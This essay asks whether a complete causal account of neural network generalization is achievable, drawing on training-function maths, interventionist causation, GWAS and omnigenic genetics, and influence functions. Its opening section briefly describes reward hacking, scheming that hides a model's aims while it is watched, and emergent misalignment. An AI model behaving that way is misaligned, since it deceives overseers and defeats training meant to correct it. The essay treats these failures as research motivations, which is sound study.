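# Whether a complete causal account of neural network generalization is achievable

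## What a complete causal account would have to contain

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training. They feed the network text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next (the loss), and shift the weights slightly to reduce the loss, many thousands of times. Later, in a much smaller round called fine-tuning, they repeat the procedure on selected examples to shape how the model answers people. Researchers use "generalization" to mean the trained model's behaviour on inputs unlike those in its training.

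The training data do not determine how a network behaves on other inputs. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can match the same data and disagree elsewhere. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained networks to classify strings of brackets, using data that two different algorithms fit perfectly. One algorithm checks that the brackets nest properly, while the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. They disagree on a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each but is nested wrongly. Some networks learned one algorithm and some learned the other, and changing the mix of training strings changed the proportions. A generalization propensity is a model's tendency to learn one behaviour rather than another when both fit the training data equally well.

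In November 2025 the AI safety researcher Daniel Tan posted an agenda, *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*. It aims to understand the complete set of causal factors that drive generalization, and to control generalization by intervening on those factors in a principled way.

His reasons concern safety. No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet in use, so its behaviour in situations outside its training depends on how it generalizes. Plaut similarly argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that a shift between training conditions and later ones is inevitable in general settings. Some kinds of misbehaviour are also hard to remove through training, because a model that games its scoring (reward hacking), or that hides its aims and behaves well while it is watched (scheming), can score as well as an honest one. An innate tendency to learn honest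 behaviour would be a fallback.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) illustrates how good scores can mislead. If a model contains several policies (ways of acting) and follows different ones in different situations, training may change which policy it expresses without changing the policies themselves. The models in the demonstration are deliberately artificial, so they show that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

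Tan wants to study propensities by pairing a narrow training signal with a test of a broader trait. His usual example is emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Researchers would then change the training, for instance by filtering the pretraining text, and see whether the broader trait changes.

A commenter on the post asked whether Tan was using "inductive bias" as a metaphor or thought that scheming could be described in low-level terms. Machine learning already has a literature on inductive bias, a learning system's built-in preference for some solutions over others, but the commenter understood the term to refer to something at a far lower level than scheming. Tan agreed about the gap and said this was why he tries to avoid the phrase. He wants an empirical science that directly studies the propensities people care about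 and is consistent with theories of simpler cases but goes beyond them. He also suggested, as one possible cause, that a model may learn a policy more easily if it already contains machinery close to that policy.

The vocabulary is less settled than the commenter supposed. UK AISI uses "inductive bias" both for the effects of low-level design choices and for whatever might steer a model towards deceiving its developers. A complete causal account would still have to show how a particular training setting makes deception more or less likely, which the institute lists among its open problems.

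### The training run as a function

Whatever the causes of generalization are, they have to enter through the training run, and a training run is a computation. It takes in five things:

weights = *A*(data, data order, architecture, optimizer, random seed)

The architecture is the layout of the network. The optimizer is the rule that turns measured error into changes to the weights, along with settings such as the size of each step. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which supplies the initial weights and any later random choices. The seed often determines the data order too, but an experimenter can vary that order separately.

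Behaviour then follows from the weights. Let φ be some measurement of the finished model, say the share of harmful answers it gives to a fixed list of questions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call the combination the training function. With *z* for the whole training setup,

*f*(*z*) = φ(*A*(*z*))

so *f* leads straight from the setup to the behaviour. Nothing in it is secret, at least to the people who run the training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight and every update, and they locate the obstacle in complexity. Each step starts from the state that the previous step left behind, so an early difference passes through everything that comes after it. The space of possible setups is also enormous. A pool of *n* examples yields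 2^*n* possible training sets, as Engstrom and colleagues note, and with only 300 examples that is already about 10^90.

### Causes as what an intervention would change

A falling barometer reading tends to accompany a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one, because air pressure drives both the reading and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to introduce the view of causation that most experimental scientists work with, on which C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. The change must be surgical, meaning that it can affect E only through C.

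The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. If we set the flame to low this way, the meat comes out rare even with the gas knob on high. The example also shows that the effect of one cause can depend on the state of the others, since turning the knob doesn't change the flame if nobody presses the igniter.

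For a training run, the effect of a cause *i* is

effect of *i* = *f*(*z* with *i* changed) − *f*(*z*)

where *i* might be one training document, which the experimenter removes before training again. Computers allow very clean interventions of this sort. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the experimenters start two branches from the same saved state of a network, with the same seed and the same sequence of data. In one branch they triple the weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero) for 200 steps and then restore it. They also run the unaltered branch twice, at early, middle and late points of training, and require the two copies to agree in every bit. Any later difference between the altered and unaltered branches must then come from the 200-step pulse.

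A result like this still comes from only one starting point. The same pulse might have a larger or smaller effect with another seed, so a claim about a cause's general effect requires an average over several runs.

### Three grades of completeness

"Complete" could mean at least three things. A complete account might let someone reproduce the trained model exactly, list every cause and the size of its effect, or give a short rule for predicting what an untried intervention will do.

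Reproducing a training run requires only the code, data and seed, plus some care with rounding, because the order of addition can change a rounded sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of pieces, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders, so the last digits vary. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration that differ only in rounding effects this small produce meaningfully different models.

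Engineers can remove this drift. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum, made each random draw depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and defined the training text as a single stream that stays the same however many machines share the work. They released a model of 1.6 billion parameters (weights) with its data, its code and a copy saved every hundred steps. An outsider can repeat any step of its training on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so they plan to have many auditors check some steps each.

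A network can therefore be reproduced exactly, but this explains very little. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that anyone can inspect all of its weights afterwards. Yet they knew nobody who felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They think a compact description is missing. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but any short list for Go would omit rules that still matter a great deal to playing well. They value the training recipe because engineers who know it can build useful variants, but they expect that what the network learns from its data will be hard to compress.

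The training function is a concrete example of the same problem. Anyone with the code can find out what removing a document does by removing it and retraining. But each run gives the answer for only one training set, and *n* documents can form 2^*n* possible training sets. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that describes everything to a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be as large as the world and of little use.

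A list of causes would be enough to predict the results of many interventions if the effects were additive, meaning that the joint effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects. For a million training documents, a million numbers would then be enough to predict the result of removing any subset. If documents also interact in pairs, so that the effect of removing one depends on whether another is present, the list needs about 500 billion more entries, and interactions among larger groups would add still more. So whether a list can be used for control depends on how the causes combine as well as on how many there are.

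A short rule would spare everyone the entries. Wang and Murfet have something partway there. They estimate a matrix χ that records how much each internal component of a network responds when a given piece of text gains a little weight in the training data. For small changes,

d*μ* = χ d*h*

where d*h* is the change in the data and d*μ* the change in the network's internal structure. Solving the equation backwards gives the data change that should produce a desired structure. In a language model of 3 million parameters they used this to speed up or delay the formation of a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. The rule is an approximation for small shifts, and χ has to come from measurements on the network.

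Prediction is much weaker for the propensities that worry safety researchers. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to show one of 24 traits at a time, such as cooperation, power-seeking or spitefulness, and measured how far all the others moved. They then compared ways of forecasting these side effects by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Forecasts by the language model Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.35, and forecasts from known correlations between human personality traits scored 0.32. Instructing a model to show the trait, without any training, and measuring its other traits gave 0.58. Running the same fine-tuning on other models gave 0.71.

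Of these four predictors, the two best are thus experiments, and those closest to a rule did worst. Some predictions were far off. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology predicts. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so chance must account for part of the shortfall, though it is hard to say how much.

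Even theorists who expect short rules do not promise them for this level. Simon and colleagues think a mathematical theory of training is emerging, but they expect it to describe coarse aggregate statistics. They place a model's personality and goals at the level of "psychology", the farthest from the physics they have in mind. The commenter's worry about scheming is close to that level.

### Few causes or many

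How long a useful list must be depends on how the effect is spread. Causation is sparse when a few causes carry most of an effect, and diffuse when very many causes carry it in small parts. Counting the causes whose effect is not zero will not separate the two, because in real measurements almost nothing is exactly zero. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012), a paper on recovering signals from few measurements, makes this complaint about the plain count and puts a steadier quantity in its place. Applied to causes with effects *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, it gives the effective number of causes:

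effective number = (|*e*₁| + … + |*e*ₙ|)² / (*e*₁² + … + *e*ₙ²)

It equals *n* when all *n* causes are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single cause dominates. Suppose five documents together raise a model's rate of harmful answers by 10 percentage points, and their effects add up. Three ways of sharing out the 10 points give very different results:

| Effects of the five documents | Plain count | Squared sum | Sum of squares | Effective number |
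|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 9.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 92.2 | about 1.1 |

The effective number depends on what counts as one cause. Splitting the 6-point document in the middle row into six paragraphs worth 1 point each raises it from 2.5 to 10, although the training text is the same. The number can also be small even when many weak causes together produce much of the effect. If one document accounts for half of an effect and a million others share the rest equally, the effective number is about 4, but removing the four strongest documents leaves almost half of the effect.

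The argument to test comes from genetics. Geneticists once hoped to find a short list of genes behind traits such as height or depression, but they found thousands of genetic differences with tiny effects. Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* describes a proposal that, in the cell types relevant to a disease, essentially all genes contribute to it. Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018) advised psychiatry to stop looking for "the ten causes" of depression and work out how to deal with a very large number of them. The same may hold for neural networks. A language model learns from an enormous number of examples, each of which shifts its weights a little, and nearly all of them might contribute to a propensity such as scheming. A complete list of causes would then exist, but it would be too long for anyone to use, and intervening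 on the causes one by one would barely change the behaviour.

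## What genetics found when it looked for the causes of complex traits

Geneticists argued for most of a century about how many causes a trait such as height has. They could begin to count them only after 2005, when the first genome-wide association study (GWAS) appeared. A GWAS looks for statistical links between a trait and variants, the places throughout the DNA where people differ, usually by one letter in a sequence of about three billion. Everyone inherits two copies of the sequence, one from each parent, so a person can carry a given letter zero, one or two times at each variant.

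### The additive model

The model behind nearly all of this work treats a trait as a sum:

trait = average + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₘ*x*ₘ + remainder

Here *x*ⱼ is the number of copies of a chosen letter that a person carries at variant *j*, and *β*ⱼ is how much each copy raises or lowers the trait. The remainder covers everything else, such as diet, illness, luck, measurement error and any effects that depend on combinations of variants. In this model, a letter that adds one millimetre per copy to one person's height adds the same amount to everybody's, whatever other variants they carry.

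A variant's contribution to the differences among people depends on how common it is as well as on its effect. For a letter with frequency *p*,

variance contributed = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*β*²

Heritability is the sum of the contributions of all the variants, adjusted for those that people tend to inherit together, divided by the total variance of the trait. It concerns differences within a population, so a gene that is identical in everyone contributes nothing to it, even if nobody could grow without that gene.

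In the nineteenth century Francis Galton collected heights from families and saw smooth variation, and Karl Pearson developed the statistics for studying it. *Beyond Mendel* (Tautz, Pallares and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the rediscoverers of Gregor Mendel's pea experiments insisted that heredity works through discrete units. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that discrete units could produce smooth variation. One variant with two equally common letters, one of which adds to height, produces three heights in the proportions 1:2:1. Ten such variants of equal effect produce 21 heights, with most people near the middle and only about one in a million at the very top. Differences in diet blur the remaining steps, and the result looks like a bell curve.

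But you cannot tell from a smooth curve how many variants produced it. Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues point out in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021) that fewer than ten can produce a nearly smooth one. They quote a 1989 review that left open whether most of the genetic variation in a trait came from 5 to 20 places in the DNA or from 100 or more.

Laboratory biologists mostly worked as if only a few genes affected each trait. Early in the twentieth century Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined the word "gene", urged experimenters to use inbred lines, because the effect of a single changed gene is clear when the rest of the DNA is nearly constant. Tautz and colleagues credit this approach with much of what biologists know about cells. They also think it taught biologists to expect one gene per trait.

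### Candidate genes

According to Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, human geneticists in the 1990s expected a handful of genes per trait and ran hundreds of studies that could detect only large effects. An influential 1996 paper calculated how many people such studies would need, assuming variants that multiplied the risk of a disease by between 2.25 and 16, effect sizes that now look far too high.

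Researchers could not afford to search all of the DNA, so they had to guess where to look. In a candidate-gene study, they chose a gene whose biology seemed relevant, read one variant in it, and compared patients with healthy people. A popular choice for depression was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein on which many antidepressants act. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, and few groups agreed. Pooling the studies did little to resolve the disagreement. Five meta-analyses of the same variant in the serotonin transporter gene estimated that it raised the odds of depression by anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, and three of the five results were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

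Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression, each at least ten times. They registered their analyses in advance and ran them on samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. Border and colleagues concluded that the early hypotheses were wrong and that the many published associations were probably false positives.

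*Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review of claims that particular genes alter how exercise affects mood, describes such claims as often biologically plausible. But it considers them statistically unlikely, because the genetic risk of depression is spread across many places in the DNA, each with a very small effect.

### How a GWAS works

In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers don't have to guess in advance which genes matter. They read or infer several hundred thousand to several million variants in each participant. For each variant, they check whether people with more copies of one version tend to have more of the trait. They correct for ancestry because groups that differ in their DNA may also differ in other ways that affect the trait, such as diet. With about a million independent tests, the usual 5 percent threshold would let through some 50,000 false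 positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept only results that would have a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁸ of arising by chance.

This strictness has a price in participants. If a variant explains a share *q*² of the variance in a trait and the study has *N* people, the evidence for it grows roughly as *N* × *q*². To have even odds of passing the threshold, this product must reach 29.7:

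*N* = 29.7 / *q*²

| Share of the variance that one variant explains | People needed for even odds of finding it |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | about 30,000 |
| 0.01% | about 300,000 |
| 0.001% | about 3 million |

For height, 0.01 percent of the variance corresponds to a common letter that makes a person about one millimetre taller.

The same arithmetic explains why small candidate-gene studies reported large effects that other groups could not reproduce. Suppose researchers test a variant that explains 0.01 percent of the variation in a trait, using 1,000 people and a 5 percent significance threshold. Their chance of a significant result is about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent chance for a variant with no effect. To reach significance, the variant must appear to explain at least 0.38 percent of the variation, which is 38 times its true share.

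A hit in a genome-wide association study identifies a region of DNA, but not which variant in that region affects the trait. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant with no effect on the trait will still correlate with it if it is usually inherited with one that has an effect. Most hits also lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and it can take years to discover which gene a variant acts on. Geneticists therefore often count loci, meaning stretches of DNA that contain at least one hit.

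Some genes have large effects, but they are exceptions. Pośpiech, Teisseyre and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* that a single gene, *MC1R*, accounts for most of the heritability of red hair that common variants explain. A few diseases, such as Huntington's, are also caused by one gene. By April 2018, according to NHGRI (2019), the US genome research institute, geneticists had found almost 5,000 common variants that raise the odds of a trait or disease by less than 50%, compared with 111 that at least triple them.

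### The height record

Height became the test case because it is easy to measure and highly heritable (about 80 percent, based on comparisons of relatives). The first three height GWASs, with more than 50,000 participants in total, found 54 loci that together explained about 5 percent of the variation. Pośpiech and colleagues call this result very discouraging. A study of some 180,000 people found 180 loci that explained about 10 percent. With 700,000 people, researchers found 3,290 variants that explained 24.6 percent.

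Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, then combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants. They found 12,111 variants. To see how discovery depends on sample size, they also re-analysed earlier studies and parts of their own data by one consistent method, which gives slightly different counts from those first published:

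| Participants of European ancestry | Variants found | Share of the genome within 35,000 letters of one |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 242,000 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 696,000 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1.6 million | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2.5 million | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4.1 million | 9,863 | 18.4% |

The number of variants found was still rising almost linearly at the largest sample sizes, but predictions of height were leveling off. Going from 2.5 to 4 million people added 40 percent more variants but increased the share of height variation explained by less than 2.7 percentage points. All 12,111 variants together explain about 40 percent of the variation in people of European ancestry, or roughly 0.003 percent per variant on average. By the formula above, a study needs about 900,000 people to have an even chance of finding a variant that explains that much.

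The list explains about 40 percent of the variation in height, close to the 44 percent or so explained by the average height of a person's parents. Together the two explain about 54 percent. They partly complement each other because siblings have the same parents but different DNA. In people of other ancestries the list explains only 10 to 20 percent, mostly because DNA letters are inherited together in different patterns and occur at different frequencies in those populations.

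The list of 12,111 hits is nearly complete for common variants, at least in Europeans. The hits fall into 7,209 stretches that cover about 21 percent of the genome. Yengo and colleagues estimated that these stretches contain essentially all of the heritability from common variants in Europeans and over 90 percent of it in the other groups. When they drew stretches around randomly chosen variants instead, those held only 27 percent, about what their size would predict. The hits also cluster near genes whose mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth, with 25 of them near one such gene, *ACAN*.

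Height has a very large number of genetic causes, but they are not spread across the whole genome. Identifying the broad biological processes involved took far fewer people than listing the individual causes. About 250,000 people were enough, and the processes identified hardly changed as millions more joined the study.

Other traits may require even longer lists. Yengo and colleagues expect that, if these traits follow the pattern of height, a map this complete would require studying about 10 million people for inflammatory bowel disease, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body-mass index.

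### Missing heritability

The first genetic variants linked to height explained 5 percent of its variation. Geneticists had already estimated, largely from studies of twins, that genetic differences explained around 80 percent, and they called the gap "missing heritability". Identical twins have the same DNA, while other twins share half of it on average, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, their extra similarity is evidence of genetic influence. This works only if identical twins do not also have more similar environments, which *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) singles out as the method's most important assumption.

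In 2010, Jian Yang and colleagues closed part of the gap without finding any new variants. They fitted all the common variants at once in people who were not close relatives, and found in effect that people with slightly more similar DNA were also slightly more similar in height. Together, the common variants accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in height. Peter Visscher, one of the geneticists behind this work, told a meeting reported by NHGRI that most of the heritability had never been missing. The individual effects were too small to pass the significance threshold. Researchers can therefore establish that a set of causes produces an effect, and measure how much of the effect it explains, long before they can identify which members of the set are responsible.

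The rest of the gap might have come from rare variants, which early GWASs did not measure. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, using the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They compared the heritability explained by 40 million variants, some found on as few as one in 10,000 copies of the genome, with estimates from relatives in the same study.

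| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from DNA sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Body-mass index | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| White blood cell count | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number of children | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Telomere length (the caps on chromosomes) | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Across 34 traits, the sequence data recovered an average of 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points and rare variants for 20. For 15 traits, the two estimates of heritability did not differ significantly. The missing 12 percent could come from even rarer variants, from long rearrangements of DNA that the sequencing method detects poorly, from the 8 percent of the genome missing from the reference sequence, or from non-additive effects that inflate the estimates from relatives. All participants had European ancestry. The researchers also chose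 traits in which rare variants had a detectable effect, so the average for rare variants may be somewhat high.

To identify the variants responsible, Wainschtein and colleagues also ran a GWAS on each trait, with up to 452,618 people. They found 12,129 associations, but on average these accounted for only 31 percent of the heritability due to common variants and 11 percent of that due to rare ones. One rare deletion explained 3 percent of the variation in the level of a liver enzyme, which is a very large effect for this field, while the typical association explained about a hundredth as much.

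Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that commentators on both sides of the old dispute about heredity accepted these results but disagreed about which side had won. The average heritability from DNA sequence was only 0.28. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* compares this with two other methods applied to other data, which also give about 30 percent. Explaining the heritability of a trait is thus much easier than explaining the trait itself. For an average trait in this collection, a perfect list of every variant and its additive effect would leave about 70 percent of the differences among people unexplained.

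### The omnigenic model

None of this explains why a trait has thousands of causes. Geneticists don't think that thousands of genes each play a specific part in building bone. In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an explanation they called the omnigenic model.

Cells use a gene by making its product, usually a protein, and how much they make depends on the products of other genes. Most variants found by GWASs seem to change how active a gene is without changing the protein itself. Wainschtein and colleagues attribute only about 17 percent of heritability to variants in protein-coding DNA.

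Suppose that a few genes, which Boyle and colleagues call core genes, act on the trait directly. For the level of some substance in the blood, these might be the genes for the proteins that make it and clear it away. Every other gene active in the same cells is a peripheral gene, which can affect the trait only by changing the activity of core genes, often through a chain of intermediate genes. The networks that link genes are dense, so a change to almost any active gene will have a tiny effect on some core gene, and there are far more peripheral genes than core ones. If 10 core genes account for 1 percent of the heritability each and 10,000 peripheral genes account for 0.009 percent each, a core gene matters about a hundred times as much as a peripheral one, but the peripheral genes together account for 90 percent of the heritability.

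Even if every active gene can affect the trait, a GWAS would not implicate all of them, because some genes have no variants that change their activity. The model also allows for "master regulators", peripheral genes that have larger effects than most because they push many core genes in the same direction.

The idea is hard to test because nobody knows the core genes for most traits. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, including Pritchard, therefore chose three substances in the blood whose biology is unusually well understood: urate (a waste product that causes gout when it builds up), the growth signal IGF-1, and testosterone. They ran GWASs on roughly 300,000 people from the UK Biobank, analysing women and men separately for testosterone.

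The strongest hits were easy to interpret. The kidneys control urate by moving it between blood and urine, and 8 of the 10 genes known to take part in this transport lay close to a hit. Earlier GWASs had helped identify some of those genes, so the agreement is partly circular. For IGF-1, 10 of the 14 genes in the pathway by which the liver releases it lay near one of the 354 hits. In women, the testosterone hits pointed to the hormone's production, and in men they also pointed to the hormonal feedback loop between brain and testes. The hits for women and men barely overlapped, and testosterone levels in the two sexes behave genetically like unrelated traits.

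Yet these well-understood pathways accounted for only about 10 percent of the heritability from common variants. The main exception was one stretch of DNA around the urate transporter gene *SLC2A9*, which alone accounted for 20 percent of the heritability of urate. Most of the rest was spread across the genome. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues compared the data with simulated traits and estimated that about 4,000 common variants affect testosterone in each sex, about 12,000 affect urate, and about 80,000 affect height. These estimates depend on the assumed distribution of effect sizes. A different method, which allowed for two classes of effect size, gave about three times as many variants for the blood traits.

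We can convert these estimates into an effective number of causes. The simulations drew effects from a normal distribution, for which the effective number is about 64 percent of the plain count. That gives about 51,000 for height and 7,600 for urate. If we add one variant that accounts for a fifth of the heritability of urate, to represent *SLC2A9*, the effective number falls only to about 6,200, so a trait can have thousands of effective causes even when one of them is important.

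The three traits support the omnigenic model's claim that core genes exist but account for little of the heritability. Its other claim, that the rest comes from variants acting through networks of peripheral genes, remained untested because testing it would have required much larger studies of how variants affect distant genes in the relevant cell types.

### Objections and a rival explanation

Naomi Wray and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, doubted that common diseases have a small set of core genes. They argued that the body has backup systems and that a disease can arise through many different combinations of small failures, which can differ from patient to patient. If they are right, searching for core genes is a poor research strategy.

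There is good evidence for genetic backups. Tautz and colleagues note that when experimenters began disabling genes one by one, disabling many of them made no visible difference. They also describe an experiment that began with 180 yeast strains, each harmed by the loss of a gene. About two-thirds recovered nearly full fitness through mutations elsewhere in their DNA.

A related suggestion is that a disease has many genetic causes because it has many biological ones. Diabetes, for instance, depends on body fat, blood lipids and the cells that make insulin, each with its own genetics. This must be part of the explanation for diseases. It does not explain urate well, because most of urate's heritability appears to act through one organ, the kidney, but the variants number in the thousands. Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Genetic studies through the lens of gene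 networks* that the omnigenic model lacks a clear statistical procedure for deciding which genes are peripheral or how much they contribute.

*Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection* (Luke O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) offered a different explanation for polygenicity, the influence of very many variants on a trait. Perhaps only a modest number of genes matter a great deal to a trait, but natural selection makes their importance hard to see. A mutation that badly disrupts an important gene tends to harm its carriers, who leave fewer children, so the mutation stays rare. Mutations with slight effects do less harm and can become common.

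The variance formula shows how this affects a GWAS. A letter with an effect of 1 unit and a frequency of 30 percent contributes 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1² = 0.42. Another letter, with an effect ten times as large but a frequency that selection has held down to 0.2 percent, contributes 2 × 0.002 × 0.998 × 10² = 0.40. Despite their unequal effects, the two letters account for nearly the same share of the differences among people. O'Connor and colleagues call this flattening. In 33 traits, they found heritability spread about four times more evenly among common variants than among less common ones, as expected if selection keeps large effects rare.

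The growth genes near the height hits fit this pattern. A single serious mutation in *ACAN* can cause a skeletal disorder, while the common variants around the same gene shift height only slightly. In additional analyses, Wainschtein and colleagues found that extremely rare variants do not account for much of the heritability of most traits, although their methods become unreliable for variants that rare. This is compatible with flattening, since a mutation that selection removes fast enough never contributes much variance, even if it drastically affects the few people who carry it.

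Flattening and the omnigenic model can both be true. Subirana-Granés and colleagues cite selection against large effects as a reason why core genes contribute so little heritability. But flattening changes what the long lists mean, because a GWAS measures only the variants that exist in a population, at their frequencies in that population. If O'Connor and colleagues are right, someone who could alter any gene at will would find a list of powerful causes much shorter than the GWAS list, whereas Wray and colleagues' view implies that even that person would find no small set of causes to work with.

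### From regulators to programs to traits

Experimenters can now do something like this in cultured cells. They silence a gene, or make the cells overexpress it, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes.

Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025), in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, used such data to look for the missing half of the omnigenic model in ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the bowel. They began with 379 genes whose mutations cause related inherited disorders and trained a machine-learning model to find other genes with similar properties, which they treated as core genes. About a third of the single-gene interventions changed the activity of core genes differently from that of peripheral genes. Genes chosen from GWAS hits, or at random, did not show this pattern. The result fits the idea that many scattered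 causes converge on a core, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the model chose core genes partly by their place in known gene networks, and genes that sit close together are likely to respond together. The paper's simulations also suggested that core genes often interact, which the original omnigenic model did not consider.

Pritchard's group took another approach in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence et al., 2025), combining two kinds of evidence. Genetic data from people who carry broken copies of a gene show whether losing that gene raises or lowers a trait. Experiments that silence the same gene in cells show which programs it controls, where a program is a group of genes whose activity rises and falls together. If losing a gene weakens a program that normally raises the trait, people with a broken copy of that gene should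 have a lower level of the trait. The effects of many genes on a trait can then be predicted from their effects on a few programs. As a first demonstration, the group built a causal graph linking genes, programs and three related blood traits.

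## How influence is spread over training examples

To measure how a document affected a model, a developer can train the model twice, with and without that document. But each run takes about as much computation as the original training, and a mid-sized collection of web text has hundreds of millions of documents, so researchers mostly estimate what retraining would show. They call this data attribution. Their main tool is the influence function, a formula statisticians devised in the 1970s, which can be applied to the finished model without retraining it.

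### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the weights *w* that make the average loss as low as possible:

*J*(*w*) = average of *L*(*x*, *w*) over the *N* training examples

where *L*(*x*, *w*) is the loss on example *x*. The gradient of *J*, written ∇*J*, lists how fast the average loss rises as each weight increases. At the lowest point every entry is zero, since otherwise a small step would reduce the loss further.

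Now give one example *x* a little extra weight, *ε*. Training settles on slightly different weights, and at the new lowest point the slopes have to cancel again:

∇*J*(*w*) + *ε* ∇*L*(*x*, *w*) = 0

Let *ε* grow from zero. The first term changes because the weights move, and it changes at the rate *H* × d*w*/d*ε*. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope changes when each weight moves, or in other words the curvature of the loss. The second term grows at the rate ∇*L*(*x*, *w*). Their sum stays at zero, so the two rates must cancel:

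*H* × d*w*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*x*, *w*) = 0

d*w*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *w*)

This gives the movement of the weights. To get the change in a behaviour φ, multiply the movement of each weight by the slope of φ with respect to that weight, and add up the results:

influence of *x* on φ = −∇φ(*w*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *w*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example, with the minus sign, is the direction in which the example moves the weights. The inverse Hessian determines the resulting shift, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small in directions where it curves steeply, because there the gradients of the other examples oppose the shift more strongly. The gradient of the behaviour converts the shift into a change in what the model does. Adding another copy of the example corresponds to *ε* = 1/*N*, and removing it to *ε* = −1/*N*.

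A model with a single weight is enough to check this. Suppose the model guesses the same number *w* every time, its loss is ½(*w* − *x*)², and the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best guess is the mean, 3, and the curvature is 1. For the example 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on the guess is 3. Adding a second 6 should therefore raise the guess by 3 × ¼ = 0.75, but the new mean is 3.6, a rise of 0.6. Removing the 6 from the original data should lower the guess by 0.75, but it lowers it by 1. These errors arise because the formula is a linear approximation to a curve. In a problem this simple, they become negligible when each example is one among a million.

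### What the approximation gives up

Several steps of this derivation fail for large networks. The Hessian, for example, has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible at that size by approximating the Hessian. They treated the layers as independent of each other and built each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, which describe the signals entering the layer and the error signals coming back to it. They also calculated influence only through the layers that process each word separately, which hold most of the weights, and ignored the attention layers, which carry information between words.

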